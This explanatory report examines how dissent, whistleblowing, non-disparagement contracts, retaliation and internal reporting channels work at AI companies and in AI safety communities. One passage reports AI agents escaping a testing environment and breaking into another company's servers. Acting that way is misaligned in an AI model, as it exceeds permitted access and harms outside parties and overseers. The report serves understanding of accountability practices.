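# Handling dissent, whistleblowing and psychological harm in AI safety organisations and forums

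## Who is involved and what can go wrong

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human catastrophe. People in the field work at the companies that build the largest AI systems, at nonprofit research groups and at the foundations that fund those groups, and they argue with one another on two online forums. Some come to object to what an employer, a funder or a colleague is doing, and some are harmed by the groups they belong to. The Institute for Law & AI, in its case for whistleblower laws, points out that employees often see wrongdoing well before the public or the government hears of it. Fear of retaliation can keep them quiet. An accusation can also be mistaken or malicious, and in a small field the accused may have as much to lose as the accuser.

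A few terms recur throughout, always in these senses:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Dissent | Open disagreement with a decision or belief of one's organisation or community, whether or not anyone alleges wrongdoing |
| Whistleblowing | Disclosure by an insider of wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation |
| Retaliation | Harm done to someone because they dissented or reported |
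| Protected disclosure | A report for which the law forbids retaliation |
| Non-disparagement clause | A contract term that forbids criticism of a company, even criticism based on public facts |
| Vested equity | Company shares or share-like units that an employee has already earned |
| Chilling effect | Silence among people who have not suffered punishment themselves but fear they would |
| Outside evaluator | An independent organisation that tests a company's AI models or investigates its incidents |
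| Contact person | Someone a community appoints to receive confidential reports about its members |
| Public accusation | A post or article that names a person or organisation and alleges misconduct, often called a callout |
| Right of reply | The chance for the accused to see and answer allegations before publication |
| Moderation | The rules and actions by which a forum limits, hides or removes posts and users |

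### The organisations and the people who move between them

The most important companies here are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Safety staff are a small minority at such firms. Olson (2026) roughly estimates in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that everyone in the industry whose job is to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

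Besides the companies, the field includes nonprofit research groups, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and outside evaluators, of which METR is the best known. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a marketplace for AI models. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI brought in METR to investigate and that METR published a detailed report in late August. Such investigations give an evaluator's staff a close view of a company's failures and make them dependent on that company's employees for information.

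Most of the philanthropic money comes from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running digest whose figures are often best guesses, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at about $400 million in 2025. The next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, directed about $60 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Jaan Tallinn's fortune, gave about $35 million. Moskovitz and Tallinn were also early investors in Anthropic. The bulletin forecasts that the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, will give $250 million in 2026, which would make it one of the field's biggest donors.

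Much of the AI safety field publishes and argues on LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI risk. The EA Forum is the main forum of effective altruism, a movement that urges people to use their money and careers where they do the most good. The movement has funded and staffed a large part of AI safety. The Centre for Effective Altruism has a community health team whose members act as contact people for the movement.

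People move easily between these organisations. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start it. In 2024, thirteen current and former company employees published the "Right to Warn" letter, which asked for freedom to raise concerns about AI. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections* reported that eleven of them had worked at OpenAI, and that one worked at DeepMind and had previously worked at Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic, led the rewriting of its main safety policy and is married to its co-founder Daniela Amodei. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes these ties and discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's primary funder.

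### Why objecting costs more here

Someone who falls out with an employer in AI safety may struggle more than they would in a large industry to find another who hasn't heard of the quarrel. The next employer may be a friend of the last one, and the same few people may review the objector's papers and grant applications. The conflict-of-interest rules of the Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team illustrate how close these ties can be. Team members try to hand a case to a colleague if the accused is a close friend, a current or former partner, a housemate or someone who has personally funded them. For complaints about a major funder of the team's work, the rules provide for alternatives such as an outside second opinion.

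Dependence on one funder can silence people even if the funder never punishes anybody. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, describes sitting in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. Lewars considers funding too concentrated if nobody else could become a grantee's majority funder after the main one left, which is the case for many grantees. Lewars advises donors and manages a fund, and so has an interest in the answer, but also sets out the case against having more funders. New funders might hire from the same pool of like-minded people, and having more funders makes it more likely that at least one will back a harmful project. Coefficient Giving has conceded that it holds a concentrated share of the field's funding and has asked others to correct its blind spots.

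The worry extends to evaluators. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which Transformer valued at roughly $37.8 billion if the company went public at its early 2026 valuation. Some of that money could reach groups that review Anthropic's safety claims. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* (2026), an essay on the EA Forum, argues that such dependence makes an organisation less able to publish findings against its donors' interests, even when everyone involved is honest. It adds that growing government funding, other foundations and the diverse views of Anthropic's staff might prevent this. METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions. The essay's argument is so far a forecast, and its first test is whether wealth from Anthropic shares supplies more than 40% of nonprofit AI safety funding within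 five years.

Secrecy also makes it harder to speak up. An engineer who suspects that a model is dangerous often cannot describe the evidence to a friend outside the company without breaking a confidentiality agreement, which makes it hard to check whether the suspicion is reasonable. In a survey of staff at leading AI companies, described in Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, roughly half were not confident they could tell whether something they had observed was seriously concerning. Most did not know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy.

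Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone has an unusually strong reason to speak. Colleagues who share that belief may have an equally strong reason to want silence, if they think a disclosure would hurt the most careful company or help a less careful rival. They then see dissent as sabotage of the mission, and a disagreement over a product launch becomes a dispute about who is endangering the world. But most employees at AI companies remain confident that they can steer the technology without great damage, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026).

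People disagree about how much fear all this produces. Gaensbauer (2022), in *The Culture of Fear in Effective Altruism*, complained of a "barrage of hostility" towards anyone who suggested that an organisation could do better. A reader replied in the comments that the community often received criticism well, at least when the critic spoke privately, addressed tactics and singled nobody out. Both accounts can be true, because naming a powerful person can still be risky in a community that welcomes private, impersonal criticism, and a complaint about misconduct has to name someone.

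### Four kinds of complaint

A procedure that suits one kind of complaint can do damage when an organisation applies it to another.

Disagreement over strategy should be handled through argument. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Coxon wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and cared more about beating each other than about safety. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. An investigator would have little to do in such a case, because the course of action is known and the dispute is over whether it is wise. Dissenters need to be able to argue their case without losing their livelihood, and they are owed an answer on the merits.

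A report of danger or lawbreaking needs somebody with the access to check it and the power to act. In July 2024, whistleblowers from OpenAI complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's non-disclosure agreements violated federal whistleblower protections, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that supports insiders. A practice can also be dangerous without being illegal. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* summarises a case from April 2025, when eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the *Financial Times* that the company had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days. Cutting a test short may break no law, and the signers of the Right to Warn letter objected that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity".

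Reports of personal misconduct, such as harassment, assault or the mistreatment of junior staff, usually concern private events with few witnesses, and technical knowledge of AI doesn't help in judging them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), an employee of Alibaba, a Chinese technology group that also develops AI, publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault in August 2021 after the company had ignored her internal complaints. Inside the AI safety community, the dispute over the small nonprofit Nonlinear began with former workers' complaints about their treatment. The community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism can talk to a person who has caused harm about changing their behaviour, bar them from its events or warn other groups, all of which are serious steps to take if the report is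 wrong.

People may suffer psychological harm even when no one is at fault. According to AIWI, more than 30 current and former xAI workers described handling users' requests for child sexual abuse material, and one quit because of the volume. A person in that position needs rest, treatment or different work, whether or not the company broke a rule. Whistleblowing can also make people ill. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) cite an earlier study of 26 pharmaceutical industry whistleblowers, half of whom reported stress-related problems such as panic attacks and insomnia.

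Real cases mix dissent, whistleblowing and psychological harm. A distressed employee may also be right about a danger, and a manager who treats the report as a symptom of distress will miss the danger. The opposite error is to treat an alleged assault as a difference of opinion and invite a forum to debate it. Organisations do better to handle these issues separately, so that a person can receive care at once while someone else checks the facts.

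### What retaliation looks like

Beri and Baker studied 30 whistleblowers from 15 industries, in cases from 1978 to 2020, and found that between 57% and 67% had faced retaliation. The range reflects cases with unclear records. Harassment was the most common form (27–37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20–30%), and at least four of the 30 received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged about half of the careers and helped between 17% and 30% of them. The sample comes from lists of famous whistleblowers, so it is poor evidence about concerns that managers resolve privately.

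In and around AI companies, people have alleged or feared most of the following:

- Dismissal. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026. They blamed their concern for safety; the company blamed breaches of its rules on sensitive information.
- Loss of earned pay. OpenAI at first made Daniel Kokotajlo's equity, worth about $1.7 million, conditional on a non-disparagement agreement, as the Harvard law student Ben Gantt recounts.
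- Penalties under a contract. A British member of parliament said that Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, faced a $50,000 fine for each breach of an order against disparaging Meta. Meta's answer was that she had signed the agreement voluntarily.
- Blacklisting and bad references. William Huesman, a former Google Cloud director, alleges in a lawsuit that a supervisor blacklisted him after he reported the supervisor's misconduct.
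- Legal action. An Alibaba vice president who had resigned over the 2021 scandal sued the woman for defamation, denying that he had ignored her complaint. Alibaba had already dismissed her for "spreading false information". OpenAI served broad subpoenas on more than seven nonprofits in 2025, including critics of the company, and one of them lost its insurance cover.
- Loss of funding, invitations or friends, and mass hostile comment online.

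The Future of Life Institute collected the Meta, Google and Alibaba cases, and AIWI the subpoenas.

The informal penalties at the end of the list are the hardest to prove, because each has an innocent explanation. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund it in order to serve Anthropic's interests. A funder that thought the group's work ineffective would also refuse. Outsiders and people deciding whether to speak up can rarely tell the two motives apart, so fear of being penalised can spread even when nobody intends it.

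Speaking up does not always end badly. In 2024, Shane Jones took his concerns about violent output from Microsoft's image generator to regulators and the public. He was still at Microsoft when AIWI's *AI and tech whistleblowers stories* was last updated in March 2026. Other whistleblowers have since founded nonprofits.

### Secrecy and publicity

Given these penalties, many insiders prefer to stay anonymous. AIWI counted 16 anonymous disclosures about AI safety in the year to February 2026, more than all the named cases it had documented over nearly a decade. But anonymity doesn't fully protect them. OpenAI reportedly built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents, and fed it news articles to work out which employees could have seen the leaked material.

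Secrecy can harm people even when nobody breaks it. If three people each report the same man to a different contact person, and all three reports stay confidential, nobody sees more than one ambiguous incident. Secrecy also harms the accused, because it is hard to rebut a charge without knowing what allegedly happened, when, and who reported it. Employees can be in this position too. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, said the company told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR.

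Publicity solves both problems by letting separate witnesses find each other and letting the accused answer openly. But it also spreads false accusations as fast as true ones, to people who may never see the correction, and exposes the accuser to everything on the list above. *Speak the truth even if your voice trembles* acknowledges that discussing unpleasant encounters between individuals earlier and more publicly would do some harm as well as good, because the current practice of reporting to the community health team at least tries to limit both false accusations and missed offenders. The post is much more critical of people who keep quiet for fear of annoying a funder.

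Unsigned public posts fall between the two. *The number of burner accounts is too damn high*, a post about throwaway identities on the EA Forum, argues that if users have good reason to hide their names, the community should fix whatever they are afraid of. But readers cannot weigh an unnamed accuser's motives, and the accused cannot easily respond. A grant-maker who hears in confidence that an applicant has harassed colleagues faces the same difficulty in deciding whether to fund the applicant. Refusing the grant without explanation may punish an innocent person, while approving it may put a harasser in charge of more staff.

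## Writing contracts that leave staff free to speak

Employees of AI companies sign away much of their freedom to speak in ordinary paperwork when they join and when they leave. The tightest restrictions combine several terms, each of which alone would still leave people room to object.

### How the terms work together

A confidentiality agreement forbids people to reveal nonpublic information, which can mean almost anything they learned at work. Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, imagines a company whose staff openly tell each other that they don't care whether its AI makes fair decisions. An employee could not repeat this outside the company, even though it reveals nothing about how the technology works. A non-disparagement clause forbids most of the remaining criticism, so someone who has signed both can safely say little about the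 company in public except praise.

Vested equity makes these promises expensive to refuse or break, because equity is often the larger part of a technology worker's pay. A private company also controls when anyone can sell. Holders usually have to wait for a tender offer, when the company occasionally lets them sell to investors, and a person shut out of it may hold shares worth millions of dollars that they can't sell. Even someone the company has never threatened therefore has a reason to stay on good terms until the next sale. If the contract is secret, outsiders may take the silence of former staff to mean that they have no complaints.

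### OpenAI's exit papers

OpenAI combined all of these terms until May 2024. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a LessWrong post that quotes the agreement, found that the company had asked departing staff for a lifelong promise not to criticise it since at least 2017. In 2017 OpenAI was a nonprofit with no equity to withhold. A former employee from that period commented that the threat to equity applied only to people employed after 2019.

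The papers staff signed when they joined OpenAI gave them 60 days after leaving to sign a general release, which usually means a waiver of legal claims. The document OpenAI then gave them went much further, requiring them to keep its terms secret "now and forever", make no disparaging statement to any third party that might harm OpenAI's reputation, and accept liability for "all damages OpenAI might incur" if they broke these promises.

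*OpenAI Fallout* (Mowshowitz, 2024) reviews documents that the journalist Kelsey Piper obtained for Vox. OpenAI gave people seven days to sign its agreements instead of 60. Its lawyer refused one person's request for more time and discouraged them from consulting an attorney, although the company extended the deadline when people insisted. When staff objected to the threat to cancel their equity, OpenAI warned instead that it could exclude them from future tender offers. A lawyer who drafts such agreements told Mowshowitz that much of this was standard and that anyone who receives equity should expect a non-disparagement clause, but thought the seven-day limit was unacceptable.

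Piper's first report appeared on 17 May 2024. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" and that he had not known what was happening. Piper's second report, on 22 May, cast doubt on this. Business Insider identified an incorporation document from April 2023 that Altman had signed, and Mowshowitz notes that such documents contained the power to take equity back. Altman may have signed without reading closely. It is harder to explain why OpenAI's chief operating officer signed exit papers with the disputed language as late as 29 April 2024, two months after the company, by its own account, noticed the problem.

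OpenAI reversed its policy on 23 May. In a memo that NBC Los Angeles quoted from a CNBC report, it told former staff that the company "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. OpenAI promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release people from old ones, except where the obligation was mutual. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), this released most former employees.

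The release had gaps. In some emails, OpenAI said only that it did not "intend to enforce" the agreement, and Mowshowitz doubted that this bound the company, since nobody had signed a new contract. The memo did not mention tender offers. One former employee realised that the email had lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on revealing that it had existed, so they wrote to the company for permission to mention it.

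The Canaries post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, but only five had by then publicly confirmed their release. The true number of people released was probably higher, because of this same obstacle. The post asked everyone who was free of the agreement to say so, which would make the silence of the rest more informative. It raised particular concern about former staff who now tested AI models or advised governments. One commenter replied that people in such jobs already avoid attacking particular companies because they don't want to seem partisan, but conceded that a hidden personal incentive is still serious.

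### Kokotajlo's choice

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as AI approached human-level ability. He refused to sign the exit agreement, which put his equity at risk. Gantt reports that the equity was worth $1.7 million, while Time gives a figure of roughly $2 million. *OpenAI Exodus*, an earlier post by Mowshowitz, puts it at 85% of his family's net worth. On the lower figure, the family had about $2 million and would have kept about $300,000 if they had lost the equity.

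Refusing gave him less freedom than these sums suggest. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, so he could not describe most of what he had seen at work. He could only criticise OpenAI using public facts and reveal the terms of the exit papers. A reader of *OpenAI Fallout* doubted that many people would, or should, pay millions of dollars to post sharper criticism that hardly anyone would notice.

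The freedom to reveal the exit terms mattered far more. Kokotajlo mentioned his refusal on LessWrong, Piper began reporting, and within weeks OpenAI had released hundreds of other people from such terms. AIWI also says the group behind the "Right to Warn" letter grew out of conversations his statement started. Someone facing the same choice today could not count on a similar effect, because Kokotajlo exposed a practice that hardly anyone outside the company knew about.

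Accounts differ on whether he lost the money. *OpenAI Exodus* says he gave it up, while AIWI says only that he risked it. In its memo, OpenAI promised that even people who had refused to sign would keep their units. If it honoured that promise, he kept his, though OpenAI did not guarantee anyone a chance to sell them.

### What other companies disclosed

The lawyer who spoke to Mowshowitz had expected similar clauses at Anthropic, and was partly right. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote on LessWrong that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms into severance agreements and some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. Severance is extra pay that a company offers mostly to people it dismisses, so someone who refused to sign would typically lose weeks or months of pay but keep their shares.

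McCandlish at first said some of the old agreements were unclear about whether people could mention them. A former employee replied that theirs had explicitly forbidden it. McCandlish then wrote that Anthropic was not claiming it had "never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement", and that everyone was now free to say they had signed one. Anthropic would still honour mutual agreements. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company publicly renounced the severance clauses in July 2024. Anthropic put much less pressure on people than OpenAI did, but its secrecy also left outsiders unable to tell which former employees were free to criticise it.

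Less came out about the other companies. One former OpenAI employee said that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had bound them only to a time-limited agreement not to poach its staff or customers, which they called far more normal.

### Protecting secrets without banning criticism

Employers have good reasons for some secrecy. A thief who obtained a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, support stronger protection for insiders but warn that too broad a law could let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors. Rivals also hire one another's staff, and xAI accused OpenAI of taking its trade secrets this way. A court dismissed the claims in February 2026 for lack of specifics but allowed xAI to try again (Chambers, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026).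 Safety work also needs some privacy, because engineers who expect all their internal messages to be published will hesitate to write that a test is worthless.

These arguments support confidentiality, but not a ban on criticism drawn from public facts. The best case for that ban concerns dismissals, where a former employee can give one side of the story in public while the company may be unable to answer without exposing private details about other staff. This is a real difficulty, but it hardly justifies a lifelong ban that also covers the company's safety record.

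*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which Hilton, Kokotajlo and eleven others signed on 4 June 2024, asks companies to accept four principles. All four of the signers who then worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Saunders, who also signed, explains the principles by the kind of information each concerns:

| What the company would commit to | Information concerned |
|---|---|
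| Make and enforce no agreement against risk-related criticism, and never punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit" | Public facts and personal opinions |
| Provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Confidential information related to the concern |
| Let staff raise such concerns openly, including with the public | The same, minus trade secrets and other intellectual property |
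| Not retaliate against people who go public after other processes have failed | All confidential information related to the concern, with no more released than necessary |

An honest company gives up very little by making the first commitment, which is worded broadly enough to cover exclusion from a share sale as well as cancellation. The last commitment is the hardest to accept, because the employee would decide when the other processes had failed. Saunders suggests that if a company promises an answer within 30 days and gives none, the employee may go to a reporter, sharing as little as possible. An employee who ignores a working process and posts intellectual property in an angry thread would have no protection. The signers accept that once an adequate anonymous process exists, people should use it first.

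Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the accompanying allegations thin. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint was that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail, as Platformer acknowledged, but so might having little to reveal.

### Why unenforceable clauses still silence people

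The broadest of these clauses can deter staff from reporting even though a court might well refuse to enforce them. For *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, interviewed four federal agencies and six organisations that advise whistleblowers or employers. Most of the specialists said that vague or sweeping agreements deter reporting because employees don't know the agreements are probably unenforceable. Employees would have to pay a lawyer to find out, and winning in court may cost far more.

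Six organisations are too few to show how common this is, but officials at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, had seen it happen. Some potential witnesses refused to talk to the agency, or told it less, because of agreements they had signed. Others cooperated only after notifying the company under investigation, as their contracts required, which gave the company time to prepare its answers.

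A former OpenAI employee who later worked at METR gives a different explanation in the comments on the Canaries post. This person had signed the exit agreement, later received legal advice that it was probably unenforceable, and never worried about the financial penalties. The signature still mattered a little, because companies won't trust an evaluator with secrets unless it has a reputation for keeping promises. In this person's experience, ordinary confidentiality agreements and the companies' informal power over researchers and their colleagues discouraged criticism more. If that is typical, removing non-disparagement clauses will change less than the 2024 scandal suggested.

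Rule 21F-17 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to it, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* says that imposing a silencing agreement breaks the rule even if it never silences anyone. The SEC took a record 11 enforcement actions against such obstruction in the 2024 fiscal year, and GAO reports that its largest penalty was $18 million. OpenAI whistleblowers alleged in a July 2024 complaint to the SEC that the company's agreements made staff give up their right to whistleblower awards, according to Longterm Wiki.

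However, the rule protects only reports to one regulator about one body of law, and a dangerous model may break no securities law. The law firm Debevoise notes in *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) that the SEC has also become less active in enforcing the rule, but warns companies that a later administration could still pursue them for fraud committed now. California's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, bars exit agreements that stop people from disclosing unlawful acts at work, but it doesn't cover lawful dangers either. Bullock and Arnold point out that OpenAI's promise not to enforce its old terms left every other company free to propose similar ones. A pending federal bill would prevent that by voiding contractual waivers of the rights it creates.

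### Choices for the drafter

A company that wants its staff to speak can define what is secret instead of forbidding statements that harm its reputation. The contract can list model weights, code, training methods, security arrangements and personal data as confidential, and leave everyone free to use public facts and give opinions. Internal discussions of risk are difficult to classify because they are often the best evidence of a danger but also have the greatest need for privacy. One compromise is to let staff disclose them to regulators and an independent body at any time, and to the public only if those bodies fail to respond.

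The exceptions should appear in the contract, where employees can see them without hiring a lawyer. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US agency that investigates many retaliation complaints, offers a model. It will not close a case with a settlement that restricts reporting, and its settlement template states that nothing in the agreement limits the right to give information to the government. An AI company would also need to add an exception for reporting dangers that don't involve breaking the law.

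Staff should see any exit terms before they accept the job, and have weeks to consider any agreement they must sign when they leave. The contract can also state that keeping vested equity never depends on signing an exit agreement, and that former employees may sell their equity on the same terms as current ones. Mutual non-disparagement agreements are harder to judge because they also protect the person who leaves. But OpenAI and Anthropic both left them in force, and Mowshowitz suspects that mainly senior people could negotiate them, so the best-informed people may be the least free to talk.

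In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly committed to removing non-disparagement clauses from their standard exit or severance papers. Meta still enforces one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable marks but found that Meta undermined the policy by enforcing the clause and suppressing dissent in other ways.

Equity can discourage criticism even without a threat. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He said he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation, though he still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI in July 2026, holds about $700,000 in shares that he cannot sell until some time after the company goes public. *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026)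 describes how Ho nonetheless told former colleagues that the leading AI companies were overvalued and advised them to sell if they could. The shares were a large part of his net worth, and he estimated that they could plausibly fall by half.

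## Building an internal channel for safety concerns

Staff who are contractually free to speak still need someone to speak to, and most start inside the company. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites SEC figures showing that the whistleblower had reported internally first in 75% of successful cases in 2021 and in 95% of documented retaliation cases. How much starting internally changes the risk of retaliation is unknown. Taken at face value, the figures would make retaliation about six times as likely for people who start internally, but they describe different groups, and an employer can hardly punish an outside reporter it never identifies.

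### Which concerns count

An internal channel should accept more than reports of lawbreaking, because a dangerous practice may be legal. xAI's policy accepts only reports of lawbreaking, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey of AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind answered that they also accept reports about breaches of their own safety frameworks (their published rules for handling dangerous models), other credible safety concerns, and pressure to suppress such concerns. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind answered that they accept reports about misleading statements to regulators, evaluators or the public about what a model can do.

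Such a wide scope creates a problem, because researchers disagree constantly about whether a test is good enough, and a compliance department can't investigate every disagreement as if it were fraud. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) therefore separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns". The company aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, assigns an investigator to interview those involved, and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the compliance team and technical experts check whether "the right decision makers" had enough information. OpenAI does not consider this a formal investigation and sets no deadline for it.

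A review that checks whether the right people made a decision with full information works for honest disagreements but poorly for broken rules. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, its main safety framework, as a safety concern, but treats intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. An engineer who discovers that a required test never took place usually cannot tell whether someone skipped it on purpose. The review could also clear a reckless decision that met both conditions. It would be safer to investigate every alleged breach of a written safety commitment, keep the lighter review for disputes over judgement, and set a deadline for both.

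### Who may report, and who reads the report

AI companies often hire contractors to attack their models to find weaknesses, so a channel only for employees would exclude some of the people most likely to find a danger. OpenAI's policy covers contractors, but OpenAI asks them to go to their own employer first unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. According to AIWI, Anthropic's policy seems to cover research partners and outside evaluators too. All four companies in the survey said they protect people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause, without requiring certainty.

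Who should receive reports is more contentious. The National Whistleblower Center, an American nonprofit, advises insiders to be wary of channels run by a legal department, because company lawyers must act in the company's interest. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) criticised OpenAI's 2024 policy on the same grounds. OpenAI has since given its compliance team the central role, but AIWI still cannot tell how independent that team is of the lawyers and executives.

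Involving lawyers can also affect who sees the evidence later. Debevoise, which advises companies, suggests that outside counsel can strengthen a company's claim that an investigation is legally privileged, which would let it withhold records from a court. An employee suing for retaliation could then be denied evidence, and AIWI notes that OpenAI does not rule out claiming privilege. A company could reduce this conflict by having someone other than its lawyers establish the facts.

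Investigators need enough technical knowledge to read a test log, or access to someone who has it. In a specialised field, the best-qualified expert may be a close colleague of the accused. Investigators therefore need the power to hire outside experts. All four companies told the Future of Life Institute that their investigators could do this without management's approval.

### Anonymity in a small team

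A company can hide a reporter's name fairly easily by using an outside platform that accepts reports from personal devices and lets both sides exchange messages. It is harder to convince staff that nobody can trace them. When the Right to Warn letter asked for verifiable anonymity, OpenAI pointed to its existing anonymous hotline and safety committee, as Computer Weekly reported. OpenAI also says in its current policy that it cannot see the metadata of anonymous reports, but staff have to take this on trust. An independent technical audit would give them a better reason to believe it.

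Even perfect software cannot keep a reporter anonymous if the details of the report identify them. If only five people could open a particular log, anyone who reads a report quoting it can narrow the source to those five, and their manager may remember which of them complained last week. In the part of its policy that applies to the European Union, OpenAI promises not to reveal information that could identify a reporter unless the reporter explicitly consents or the law requires it. Elsewhere, it promises only to limit information to people who need to know. OpenAI could extend the stronger promise to researchers in San Francisco, who face the same risk.

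Investigators can ask several teams for similar records so that the request doesn't identify the reporter. They can also ask the reporter which details are safe to mention. These steps may not work in a team of three. Because a false promise of anonymity is worse than no promise, the investigator should then tell the reporter this before questioning anyone.

### Deadlines and answers

Google DeepMind described the strictest timetable in the survey, with an acknowledgement within seven days, updates within 30 and a final outcome within 90. If the company misses a deadline, staff may go to its leadership and to regulators. An outcome after 90 days would come too late for someone worried about a model due for release next week, so the timetable should also depend on when the company will make the disputed decision. American companies have a legal reason to act quickly when a complaint involves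 a possible crime. Debevoise describes a Justice Department programme under which a company that reports itself within 120 days of an internal complaint, and meets other conditions, can expect to avoid prosecution.

The reporter also needs an answer with reasons. Debevoise recommends explaining the costs and risks of the alternatives, because a person with a valid concern may not know what else the company had to consider. The reporter might learn that another team had already run a test they thought was missing. They might also learn that the company has misunderstood the problem, which is useful only if they can appeal. OpenAI promises to say when a safety review has ended, but AIWI found no appeals process in OpenAI's policy.

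### Going past the accused manager

No one should decide a complaint about themselves or someone they manage. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, puts a Responsible Scaling Officer in charge of carrying it out. In the July 2026 version, staff can report breaches to that officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The safeguard would be stronger if Anthropic also required this board member to be independent of management.

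OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns a misconduct case and may notify the board's audit committee of serious allegations. But AIWI found no separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders. In the survey, xAI's list of recipients included managers, lawyers, human resources and public authorities, but no board member.

Boards also need records that connect separate reports of the same problem. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes how several whistleblowers at the aircraft maker Boeing had each seen safety hazards but did not know of one another, so none could show how widespread the problem was. Anthropic promises to document every report and its findings, and to update its board each quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate.

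Other companies have published little about how they check whether their channels work. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored all eight companies it assessed at zero for measuring outcomes such as delays, retaliation and reporters' satisfaction. Counting reports is not enough, because a year without any could mean that staff had no concerns or that they were afraid to raise them.

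### What California requires

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required "large frontier developers" to provide an anonymous internal channel. These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. When the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* appeared in January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both conditions.

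An employee may use the channel to report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's transparency rules. The company must update the reporter every month, so a one-way hotline is not enough. It must also share reports and its responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes that this requirement does not apply to an officer or director whom the report accuses. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* adds that employers must notify staff of their rights in writing every year and have them acknowledge the notice.

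The law sets a high threshold for danger. A catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also take one of a few forms, such as a model helping to build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Gantt points out that a chatbot that fosters emotional dependence and contributes to psychotic episodes would probably not qualify.

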